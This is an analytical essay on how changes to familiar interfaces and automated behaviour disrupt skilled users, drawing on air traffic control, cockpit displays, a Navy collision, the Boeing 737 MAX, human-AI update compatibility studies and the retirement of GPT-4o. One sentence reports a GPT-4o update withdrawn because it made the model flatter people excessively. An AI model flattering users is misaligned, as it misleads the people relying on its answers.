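A change that looks small to a designer can still disrupt a practised movement. In November 2024, Spotify users complained about a new Create button for making playlists, which they could already do. Creative Bloq's *Spotify's latest UI design change is driving people crazy* quotes one who kept hitting it instead of the library button. The update was incremental by most measures, but it interfered with a habit. A new function in an unused corner of the screen might not have bothered anyone.

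Jussi Jokinen and colleagues built a computer model that predicts how people learn where things are on a screen or keyboard. It combines long-term memory, short-term visual memory and eye movements, and they based it on measurements of where people looked and how long they searched. Someone who has learned a layout can look almost straight at the right place. When the layout changes, the remembered place is wrong and they have to search again.

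Aalto University's *People find changes in user interfaces annoying* uses a model to estimate how much longer people who know the standard QWERTY keyboard take to find a key after changing to another. The estimate is 0.6 seconds on the Dvorak keyboard, which has a reputation for better ergonomics, and 0.4 seconds on the Sath keyboard, which was designed for people who already know QWERTY. At those rates, searching for 500 keys would take five minutes longer on the Dvorak keyboard and a little over three minutes longer on the Sath.

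The compromise therefore removed only a third of the delay. This matters for gradual change because each small step can disrupt people again. If the delay wore off equally quickly each time, two successive changes that each slowed people by 0.4 seconds would lose them a third more time in total than one change that slowed them by 0.6 seconds. People might still prefer the two smaller changes, since they would never be as slow as after the larger one.

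The maze experiment by Rosman and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing gradual and sudden change. In it, an intermediate method reduced the dip in performance. But the researchers measured speed, not acceptance. They assumed that people become more frustrated the longer a maze takes and eventually give up on an interface, but acknowledged that they had not observed this. The intermediate method also taught people part of the final one, and a step they have to unlearn would probably help less.

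### Trials that end too soon

Software companies often test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. These trials have a control group, which Google's account of Drive lacks. Their results can still be misleading if the trial ends while people are reacting to the newness of the change.

*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes two ways an effect can change as users learn. With a novelty effect, people are eager to try something new but lose interest, so early results overestimate the long-term benefit. With a primacy effect, the benefit grows as people get used to the change, so early results underestimate it. Change aversion can lower those early results further.

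In an invented example, a company tests a redesign that slows people down at first but eventually helps them finish 4% more tasks. It also tests a new button that people try out of curiosity but that reduces the number of tasks they finish by 1% in the long run. The temporary part of each effect halves every week.

| Change in tasks finished | Redesign | New button |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | −10.0% | +8.0% |
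| Week 2 | −3.0% | +3.5% |
| Week 4 | +2.3% | +0.1% |
| Week 8 | +3.9% | −0.9% |
| Average of weeks 1 and 2 | −6.5% | +5.8% |
| Average of all eight weeks | +0.5% | +1.2% |

If the company decided after two weeks, it would reject the redesign and keep the button, and both decisions would be wrong. Even the eight-week averages favour the button, because they include the first few weeks. The company would have to track how the effect changes over time and give most weight to the latest weeks. It could also look separately at new customers, who have no old habits to unlearn and to whom everything is equally new.

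In Rosman and colleagues' experiment, the share of people choosing the faster key sequences passed half only after about four rounds. Anyone who had stopped the experiment in the second round would have concluded that people preferred the slower method.

The eWrite experiments are vulnerable to the opposite error. People who received three updates got the last one five minutes before they answered the questionnaire, when any novelty effect would have been near its strongest. Amirpur and colleagues recommend experiments that question people several times over a period of weeks.

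Studies that follow software users over time are still hard to do. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025), a workshop plan, sets aside an hour for researchers to identify the challenges of such studies and another to design some. There is little public data on how people use a product in the months after a redesign, though large software companies presumably have plenty.

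One of those companies could test gradual change against a redesign by giving one random group of users a complete redesign on a single day and another group the same changes in monthly steps. It would need to follow both groups for at least a year, recording how fast they worked, how satisfied they were and how many left.

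## What happened when operators' interfaces were replaced

Air traffic controllers who dislike a new radar display can't switch to a rival product, as music app users can, so their continued use of it doesn't show that they accept it. They may be able to delay a new system through their union, which individual customers can rarely do. Their employers train them, but mistakes they make while learning on the job can hurt people. Results from consumer software may therefore not apply to control rooms and cockpits. Most of the evidence on operators comes from audits, accident statistics and investigations.

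### The controllers and STARS

In September 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, hired Raytheon to replace the computers and displays that controllers use to guide aircraft near airports. The new equipment was called the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, or STARS. The FAA planned to install it at 172 sites for $940 million, starting with Boston in December 1998.

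Controllers who assessed the STARS air traffic control system in 1997 found 98 usability problems, according to Nextgov's *New air traffic control system highlights need to consider human factors*. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General described the main ones to Congress that October in *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997).

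STARS displayed information in opaque windows that hid any aircraft behind them. Menus replaced many of the knobs that controllers could turn without looking away from the traffic. Changing the brightness, which used to take one turn of a knob, now took four keystrokes and a trackball. The new keyboard was laid out like a personal computer's instead of alphabetically. The trail showing where each aircraft had been became a row of widely spaced dots.

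Dislike of change can't explain all of these complaints. The keyboard was mainly a problem of negative transfer, and would have bothered controllers less as they practised. But an opaque window hides an aircraft from experts and beginners alike. The brightness control falls in between, because controllers would have become faster at the four keystrokes but would still have had to make them.

The FAA could have found most of this earlier. To save time, it bought a system that Raytheon had developed for other countries and allowed 25 months for development and testing that were estimated to take 32. In its project plan, the FAA admitted that this schedule left no time for human factors design. It planned a human factors evaluation of the original design but never carried it out.

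Controllers helped write the requirements, and one led the working group, but this did not prevent design problems. For example, the contract asked for a shelf with room for two pads of paper. The workstation had one, but controllers could use the space only by pushing the keyboard and trackball into an awkward position. A controller trying a prototype would probably have noticed this within minutes. Yet the FAA did not ask controllers from a range of sites to try the system until about a year after it signed the contract.

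### What the complaints cost

In 1999 the FAA added three years and more than $460 million to its plans for STARS, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Terminal Modernization* (2004). The auditors attributed the increase to the human factors problems, which required extensive new software and hardware. A table in the same audit, however, shows the completion date moving by only two years, from 2005 to 2007.

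The interface probably doesn't account for all of it. Raytheon had already missed a software deadline in September 1997, because it had been slow to hire developers and had to write more software than expected, and the writing was going more slowly than expected. In 1997 the DOT Office of Inspector General had an estimate for only one repair, making the windows transparent, which would take two months and $1 million.

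Costs also kept rising after 1999.

| Year of estimate | Cost | Systems | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $940 million | 172 | 2005 |
| 1999 | $1,403 million | 188 | 2007 |
| 2002 | $1,690 million | 182 | 2010 |
| 2003 | $1,724 million | 172 | 2010 |

The later cost increases had more to do with software faults found in testing. Even after the FAA had installed STARS at more than 25 sites, the system's tracking software could lose accuracy when aircraft climbed or descended, or drop the labels that identified them. Familiar controls would not have prevented these faults. The contract also required the government to pay for most overruns, which gave Raytheon less reason to avoid them.

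While it waited for STARS, the FAA installed a different system, Common ARTS, at 141 sites between 1998 and 2003 for about $239 million, or $1.7 million per site. By April 2004, the FAA had cut its commitment to STARS to 50 sites at a cost of $1.46 billion, or $29 million per site.

That comparison is biased in favour of Common ARTS. The STARS figure includes more than $500 million for development, and every STARS site received colour displays, whereas most Common ARTS sites kept their old ones. Many Common ARTS sites were also small. New displays and related upgrades would have cost another $235 million by rough estimates, bringing Common ARTS to about $3.4 million per site, still much cheaper than STARS.

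With Common ARTS, the FAA replaced the computers while most controllers kept their familiar displays. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the system performed well, which is some evidence for keeping familiar interfaces, but the old displays also caused problems. In Denver they froze about 100 times in three and a half years, and each restart took at least 90 seconds. At four large sites they prevented the FAA from installing a safety improvement that accident investigators had recommended after a mid-air collision in 2000. The auditors compared costs, deadlines and functions, but did not measure whether controllers made fewer mistakes with one system than with the other.

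### A replacement that went better

The FAA had more success at the centres that control aircraft at high altitude between airports. An earlier project had tried to replace old equipment there and add new functions at the same time. Its successor, the Display System Replacement, replaced the controllers' workstations first and left most new functions for later. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, testified in *Air Traffic Control* (1999) that the FAA had developed the system within the planned cost and schedule.

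GAO credited both this incremental approach and the FAA's closer work with the people affected. In 1996 the FAA signed two agreements with the controllers' union, one of which required a scientific evaluation of the interface and a study of its effects on operations. STARS had no comparable agreement at that stage. Either difference could explain the better result, and one project isn't enough to determine which mattered more.

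It is also debatable whether this change was gradual for controllers. The functions arrived in steps, but the workstation was replaced all at once. GAO noted that the transition, along with other factors, affected air traffic services at the first centres to change over.

### Screens in small aircraft

Makers of small aircraft changed their cockpits even faster, replacing round dials with computer screens (a "glass cockpit") between about 2002 and 2006. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined aeroplanes had glass cockpits.

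The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports a study of whether the screens had made flying safer. Investigators compared 8,364 single-engined aircraft built in those years. Those with screens had proportionately fewer accidents, but a higher rate of fatal ones. The details below come from three summaries of the study: the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement*, Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, and Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*. The percentages and the rates per 1,000 aircraft are calculated from the counts.

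| | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The last two rows point in opposite directions. The aircraft with dials flew more hours each, so they had more opportunities for an accident. Calculating accidents per flight hour corrects for this, but leaves only two years of data and very few fatal accidents. The total accident rates for those two years were almost identical, at about 3.7 per 100,000 hours.

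The NTSB warned that aircraft with dials and aircraft with screens did different kinds of flying. Flight schools used a larger share of the aircraft with dials, for short trips near an airport. Accidents on such flights often happen at low speed during take-off or landing, and people usually survive them. The aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal.

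A difference like this can create a gap in the fatal accident rate even if the displays have no effect. Suppose every aircraft has 0.2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours of instruction and 1.2 per 100,000 hours of personal travel. If instruction makes up 75% of the hours flown with dials and 20% of the hours flown with screens, the overall rate is 0.45 with dials and 1.0 with screens. These invented figures nearly reproduce the NTSB's result.

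The pilots' association AOPA objected in *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions* that the study ignored the purpose of the flights. This is not quite fair, because the investigators did separate instruction from personal and business flying. Aircraft with and without screens had equally low fatal accident rates in instruction, but on personal and business flights the rate was still higher with screens. Purpose therefore can't be the whole explanation, although personal flights vary from short trips on sunny afternoons to long ones at night in cloud.

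Among the pilots who had accidents, those flying with screens were also older, had more flight hours and were more likely to hold an instrument rating. This does not clearly support the prediction that practised operators have the most trouble with a new interface, because experienced pilots are also more likely to make long trips in bad weather, and the records did not show how long each pilot had used the new displays.

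### The same aircraft with both kinds of panel

Kenny's later analysis, *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, covers more than 20,000 aircraft and accidents from 2001 to 2010. AOPA, whose safety institute produced it, represents people who own and fly these aircraft, but the analysis addresses an important weakness in the NTSB's method. Screens arrived at the same time as fast new models from Cirrus and Columbia, nearly all of which had them, so Kenny compared dials and screens within groups of similar aircraft.

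The rates here are fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years, calculated from Kenny's counts. An aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year, typically about 100 hours of flying.

| Type of aircraft | Dials | Screens |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28, often used as trainers | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Older designs with at least 200 horsepower | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.93 | 1.80 |
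| All three groups together | 1.10 | 1.27 |

The aircraft with screens had the lower rate in each group but the higher rate when the groups were combined, an effect called Simpson's paradox. It happened because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which had the most fatal accidents for their time in service, accounted for about half of the time in service for aircraft with screens but less than 4% for those with dials.

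This is good evidence that the overall gap came largely from the aircraft and how people used them. It is weaker evidence that screens save lives, because the trainers with screens had only four fatal accidents and the Cirrus and Columbia aircraft with dials had only six. Kenny concludes that the differences between dials and screens were minimal.

However, accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings were more frequent with screens in all three groups, by 12% in the trainers and 23% in the more powerful older designs. This is surprising, because pilots mostly look outside at those moments. The new panels show airspeed and altitude as numbers on moving tapes, and a pilot may take longer to read a tape than the angle of a needle.

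Kenny takes the consistency of this result as a sign that it is real, and found the same pattern within individual aircraft models. But those comparisons reuse many of the same accidents, so they add less support than they appear to. Kenny also could not tell whether pilots had temporary trouble while learning or whether tape displays are worse for landing. If the problem is temporary, it should shrink as more pilots learn to fly with screens from the start.

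More recent figures don't settle the matter. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives an estimated 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for 2024, the lowest since the agency began tracking in 2009, but does not separate aircraft by type of display. General Aviation News (2026) reports that the share of US safety reports involving automation rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 11.2% in 2024. That could reflect more confusion, more automation in use, or pilots who are more willing to report confusion.

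The NTSB's advice on training depends less on these statistics. In 2007, the tube that measures air pressure for the airspeed reading became blocked on a plane flying near Luna, New Mexico. On dials, the blockage would have affected only the airspeed, but the plane had screens, so the pilot also lost the altitude and rate of climb, and the display showed only that a computer had failed. A pilot who can read every number on such a screen may still not know how it will fail. The NTSB recommended training on the particular equipment in each aircraft, with simulators for failures that would be dangerous to practise in the air. It thought knowledge of one maker's display was unlikely to transfer to another's.

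### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the *Alnic MC*, a tanker it was overtaking in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

The destroyer's crew used touchscreens to steer and to set the speed of its two propellers. The helmsman was doing both jobs when the commanding officer ordered the crew to staff a second station, the lee helm. The crew meant to transfer only propeller control to it, but someone transferred the steering as well without realising it. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and thought the ship had lost its steering, though the crew could have steered from the lee helm throughout.

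A sailor at the lee helm then tried to slow the ship. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, so only one propeller slowed, and the imbalance turned the ship faster towards the tanker. The sailor did not notice the mismatch.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew had also been steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The investigators recommended more automation in steering, advising the Navy to have its crews use the computer-assisted mode except in emergencies.

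Investigators also blamed the design of the touchscreens, which had "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" (quoted in Schogol, 2019, *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*). Training and design are hard to separate here, because a complicated interface needs more training. Some sailors permanently assigned to the ship also misunderstood the system, according to the investigators' report, quoted in TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions*. The Navy's own investigators found that the Navy had not clearly told operators about the system's "known vulnerabilities", according to an article on gCaptain. Supporters of trust calibration would call that a failure to share evidence.

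According to the same article, the system had been in use for years without a major incident. As with the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS, that record was weak evidence about a rare combination of events.

### Why the throttles came back

In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touchscreens, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said the most common request was for usable throttles, and called the touchscreen system "overly complex".

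The survey measured which controls sailors preferred but did not test how well they steered with them. The sailors answered it after a collision that had killed ten of their colleagues, and they may have preferred levers partly because they already knew them. A better argument for levers is that two of them side by side let everyone on the bridge see at once when the propellers are set to different speeds. A lock can also hold the two levers together. Supporters of continuity and of ecological displays could both cite this design, since it is familiar and makes an important relationship visible.

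Physical throttles would probably have helped the crew notice the mismatch. They would not have prevented the first mistake, the accidental transfer of steering.

Schogol reports that the Navy planned to keep the touchscreens and add the throttles alongside them, starting with one destroyer in the summer of 2020. Progress has been slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that sailors from USS *Fitzgerald* practised with the new equipment in a laboratory in May 2023 because their ship would not receive it until the following year. This practice let them get through some of the dip in performance before they were at sea.

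A slow changeover also means sailors who move between ships may find different controls on each. The touchscreen consoles and their software already varied from ship to ship before the collision, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen so that sailors would not have to search for it.

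### Old and new controls in one room

Companies that modernise a nuclear power station's control room in steps may put new screens next to panels that are decades old. If a plant replaces a fifth of its panels each time it shuts down to refuel, every 18 months, its operators will work with a mixture of old and new equipment for six years.

Operators can check a new screen against an instrument they know, but they also have to remember which conventions apply to each. STARS maintenance technicians had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they used one screen for the main system and another for the backup. The main system's screen signalled a fault with colour and flashing, while the backup's used colour alone. A technician who had learned to look for flashing could miss a fault on the backup screen, even if each screen was adequate by itself.

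In the nuclear simulator trial by Lau and colleagues, licensed crews did better with ecological displays than with improved versions of the old panels, though only in the early stage of unforeseen faults. A plant that only improved its existing panels could therefore miss this benefit. But the trial compared finished designs and did not follow crews through years of partial replacement, so it can't show whether replacing panels in stages causes fewer errors than replacing them all at once.

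### Comparing sites that change at different times

An investigation can show how a design allowed a particular mistake, and an audit can show what user testing would have caught, but neither can show how many mistakes the same operators would have made with the old interface. Investigators study the ship that collided, so there are no reports on ships where sailors transferred the steering by accident and someone noticed in time.

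Accident rates can fill this gap only with a great deal of data. Suppose aircraft with dials have one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, and screens would prevent a quarter of these accidents. Researchers would need about 22 million flight hours for each kind of display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test. That is 22,000 aircraft of each kind flying 100 hours a year for ten years. Kenny had roughly 40% of the necessary hours for dials and 20% for screens.

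Employers could learn more from the staged way they already introduce new equipment. The FAA planned to install STARS in three phases, and the Navy changed its destroyers one by one. If an employer put the most urgent sites first and chose the order of the rest by lot, researchers could compare sites that had changed with those still waiting. They could do this without waiting for accidents by giving crews at both kinds of site the same simulator test, with a lost sensor or an accidental transfer of control, and timing how long each crew took to notice.

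## What happens when behaviour changes behind a familiar interface?

Operators who have used a control panel for years know what to expect from the automation behind it. If the automation changes but the panel doesn't, they keep those expectations even though their experience no longer justifies them.

Supporters of all three views expect this to cause trouble, but they disagree sharply about what is to blame. The familiar look that supporters of continuity recommend does harm here, though they can answer that transfer of training justified keeping a control's look only if its function stayed the same. Supporters of calibration blame operators' habit of treating the old machine's record as evidence about the new one. Supporters of redesign blame a display that never showed the process well enough for operators to notice the change themselves.

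### A new function in an old cockpit

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it decided to modify its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The larger engines of the new model, the 737 MAX, did not fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could then pitch the nose up further and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a manoeuvre required for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

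Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The most detailed official account is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records and other official investigations.

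Pilots can move between versions of an aircraft by training only in the differences. The FAA grades this training from Level A to Level E. For Level A, pilots may just read a bulletin. Level B can consist of lessons on a computer and a test, while Level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing made Level B a design objective for the 737 MAX, so that pilots of the previous model, the NG, would need no simulator training. The FAA provisionally agreed in August 2016 and estimated that the computer lessons would take about two hours.

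Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on that contract alone.

The objective also prevented at least one improvement. In 2013 an engineer proposed an airspeed indicator that would calculate the speed independently, so that pilots could compare it with the measured speed. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

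### Why MCAS was missing from the manual

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. This was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system.

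In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further at those speeds. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, because it operated far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA agreed, but the officials involved did not know about the redesign. Committee staff could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it, or whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

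Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later testified that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than teach them system details. This principle is reasonable, since too much information can make people perform worse, but it works only if pilots can handle a system's failure without knowing about the system.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, though no rule required the company to do so.

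### Two accidents

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The plane then landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches.

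A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The Indonesian investigators thought that pilots who did not know about MCAS might have mistaken its movements for speed trim, which they would have known from older 737s.

On March 10, 2019, one of the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

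Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS on November 10, 2018, four months before the second accident, because airlines had asked for more information. Secrecy about the system's existence therefore can't fully explain that accident. The written notice was not enough to save the Ethiopian pilots, whatever they had read. The captain had more than 5,500 hours of experience on 737s but reportedly had not trained in the airline's MAX simulator.

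### Concealment, one sensor and certification

The House committee attributes the accidents to a combination of failures and does not say how much each contributed. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was the most direct technical failure, because false readings from that sensor triggered it in both accidents. Comparing the plane's two sensors would probably have prevented both accidents. A Boeing employee had asked about this weakness in 2015, but the chief project engineer who approved the redesign in 2016 told committee staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Part of the problem was therefore ignorance inside Boeing rather than concealment.

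The strongest evidence of concealment concerns what Boeing told pilots and airlines. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80% of MAX aircraft it did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell airlines until after the first accident. Lion Air's August 2018 manual described the alert as if it worked.

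Boeing was more open with regulators and told the FAA that MCAS existed. It also described the system to the airline Southwest in a 2014 presentation. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, another official investigation, found that different groups at the FAA had received fragments of the information, which made it hard for anyone to see what MCAS could do. Its members thought the FAA would probably have looked harder if the agency's technical staff had known the details.

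The FAA also let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the 10-second response and did not report it to the agency.

The concealment of MCAS probably mattered most in the first accident, because it left the pilots without a correct explanation. But the crew the day before had recovered without knowing about MCAS, which suggests that recognising the stabiliser as the problem was more urgent than knowing which software was moving it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, testified that pilots needed a display showing when MCAS engaged and how it affected the aircraft's trim. Boeing had considered a light in 2012, but only to show that MCAS had failed to activate. The light would have made pilots aware that the system existed without showing them that it was pushing the nose down by mistake.

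The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 after requiring changes. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The alert now works on every aircraft, and pilots have to train in a simulator before they fly the MAX.

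### A better adviser and a worse result

AI developers change behaviour behind a familiar interface whenever they replace a model without changing the program around it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much this disrupts what users have learned. Its example is a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust the system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the predictions for those patients.

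Update compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 90. If 8 of the new model's 10 errors fall among the 80 cases the old one gets right, both models are right in 72 cases, and compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9.

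A careful user has learned exactly which 80 cases the old model handles well. The user accepts its advice on those 80 and works alone on the other 20, getting 19 of those right.

| What the user does | Right with the old model | Right with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only on the 80 familiar cases | 99 | 91 |
| Accepts all advice | 80 | 90 |
| Learns exactly where the new model fails and works alone there | – | 99.5 |

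The last row assumes that the user is still right 95% of the time when working alone.

After the update, the careful user gets eight fewer correct answers and the careless user gets ten more. The update therefore harms the people who understood the old model best. A company with equal numbers of both might still think it had helped everybody, because the average number of correct answers would rise from 89.5 to 90.5.

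This can happen even when the new model is not unusually bad. The familiar cases make up 80% of the total and contain 80% of the new errors, as would be expected if the errors fell at random. A developer who wants to protect careful users has to work to keep new errors out of the cases the old model got right.

An update's effect on a particular user depends on whether the new errors fall where that user trusted the old model. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors in those cases. Our careful user would lose nothing if all 10 errors fell among the 20 cases the user already handles alone.

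### Marvin and the boxes

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper by the same group, describes an experiment in which paid online workers decided whether boxes of various shapes and colours were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead use a method that was always right but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a particular kind of box, such as blue squares. Workers saw the result after each box, so they could learn when to trust Marvin.

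Halfway through 150 boxes, some workers received an update that made Marvin right 85% of the time. A compatible update removed some of the old errors and added no new ones. For example, Marvin might be wrong only about small blue squares. An incompatible update made Marvin wrong about boxes it used to get right.

Workers did better with the compatible update than with no update, and worse with the incompatible one than with either. The incompatible update hurt their performance even though it made Marvin more accurate, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

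The payments made this result likely. A worker who always knew when to accept would earn $2.40 from 75 boxes with the old Marvin and $2.55 with the new one, a gain of 15 cents. Accepting a wrong answer costs 16 cents, so one unforeseen error cancels that gain. Bansal and colleagues chose the penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the experiment is good evidence for such work. An incompatible update could still be worth having if a mistake costs no more than a correct answer earns.

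The group also trained pairs of models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. The first model in each pair learned from 200 examples and the second from 5,000. The second always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Models trained on 200 examples probably get many cases right by luck, so updates to a mature product may be less disruptive.

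Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the new model to minimise:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old model got right

If λ is 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as any other error. Raising λ makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. In the group's tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they tried to gain more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users. The benefit varied greatly between users, and some versions made the trade-off worse on average.

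### Answers that language models lose

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looks for negative flips in six updates to openly available language models, covering about two years of releases. On a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, the old model correctly chose the blue whale, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

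The study found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain such losses, and explained less of them as the tasks got harder. No single warning sign worked for every kind of task, so it may be hard to add a simple indicator that an answer has become less reliable.

The count of negative flips can also mislead, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90% of the time. If researchers ran it twice and treated the second run as an update, compatibility would be about 0.9, even though the model had not changed. They should compare an update's compatibility with this baseline rather than with 1.

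Recent proposals for reducing the losses mostly concern how developers build the new model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a way to train classification models that preserves how strongly they favour the right category over the others. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting internal components to restore a lost ability without retraining. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes preserving correct answers from two other kinds of compatibility, which concern merging the models' parameters and keeping their internal representations comparable. Preserving correct answers would benefit users most directly, because they see the answers.

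A system's behaviour may also change because developers replace a component other than the language model. Many AI systems use a retriever to find relevant documents, and *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens to individual queries when developers replace it with an independently trained one. Like the earlier work it builds on, it allows that results can get worse on some queries even when the average improves.

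These studies compare models' outputs. They do not show how long users take to notice the difference, or whether users stop trusting the model where they should, which Bansal and colleagues tried to measure.

### The end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Many users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

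OpenAI had announced the change, and the new model had a new name. But GPT-4o had already changed under its old name. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter people excessively. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This is closer to the MAX, because a different model could answer in the same window. OpenAI had announced the practice in general terms earlier that month, but a user in mid-conversation might still not expect it.

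OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Developers who used the model in their own software also lost access to its latest version that month. They could still use a fixed copy dated November 2024, but Wu found that OpenAI had not provided a fixed copy of the latest version.

The protests are evidence that replacing a model can upset people, but they don't all concern the loss of calibrated trust. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Of these posts, 99 expressed only reliance, 309 only attachment and 93 both.

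*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the movement as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This fits many of the posts but is too sweeping, because some people described damage to their work. One had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

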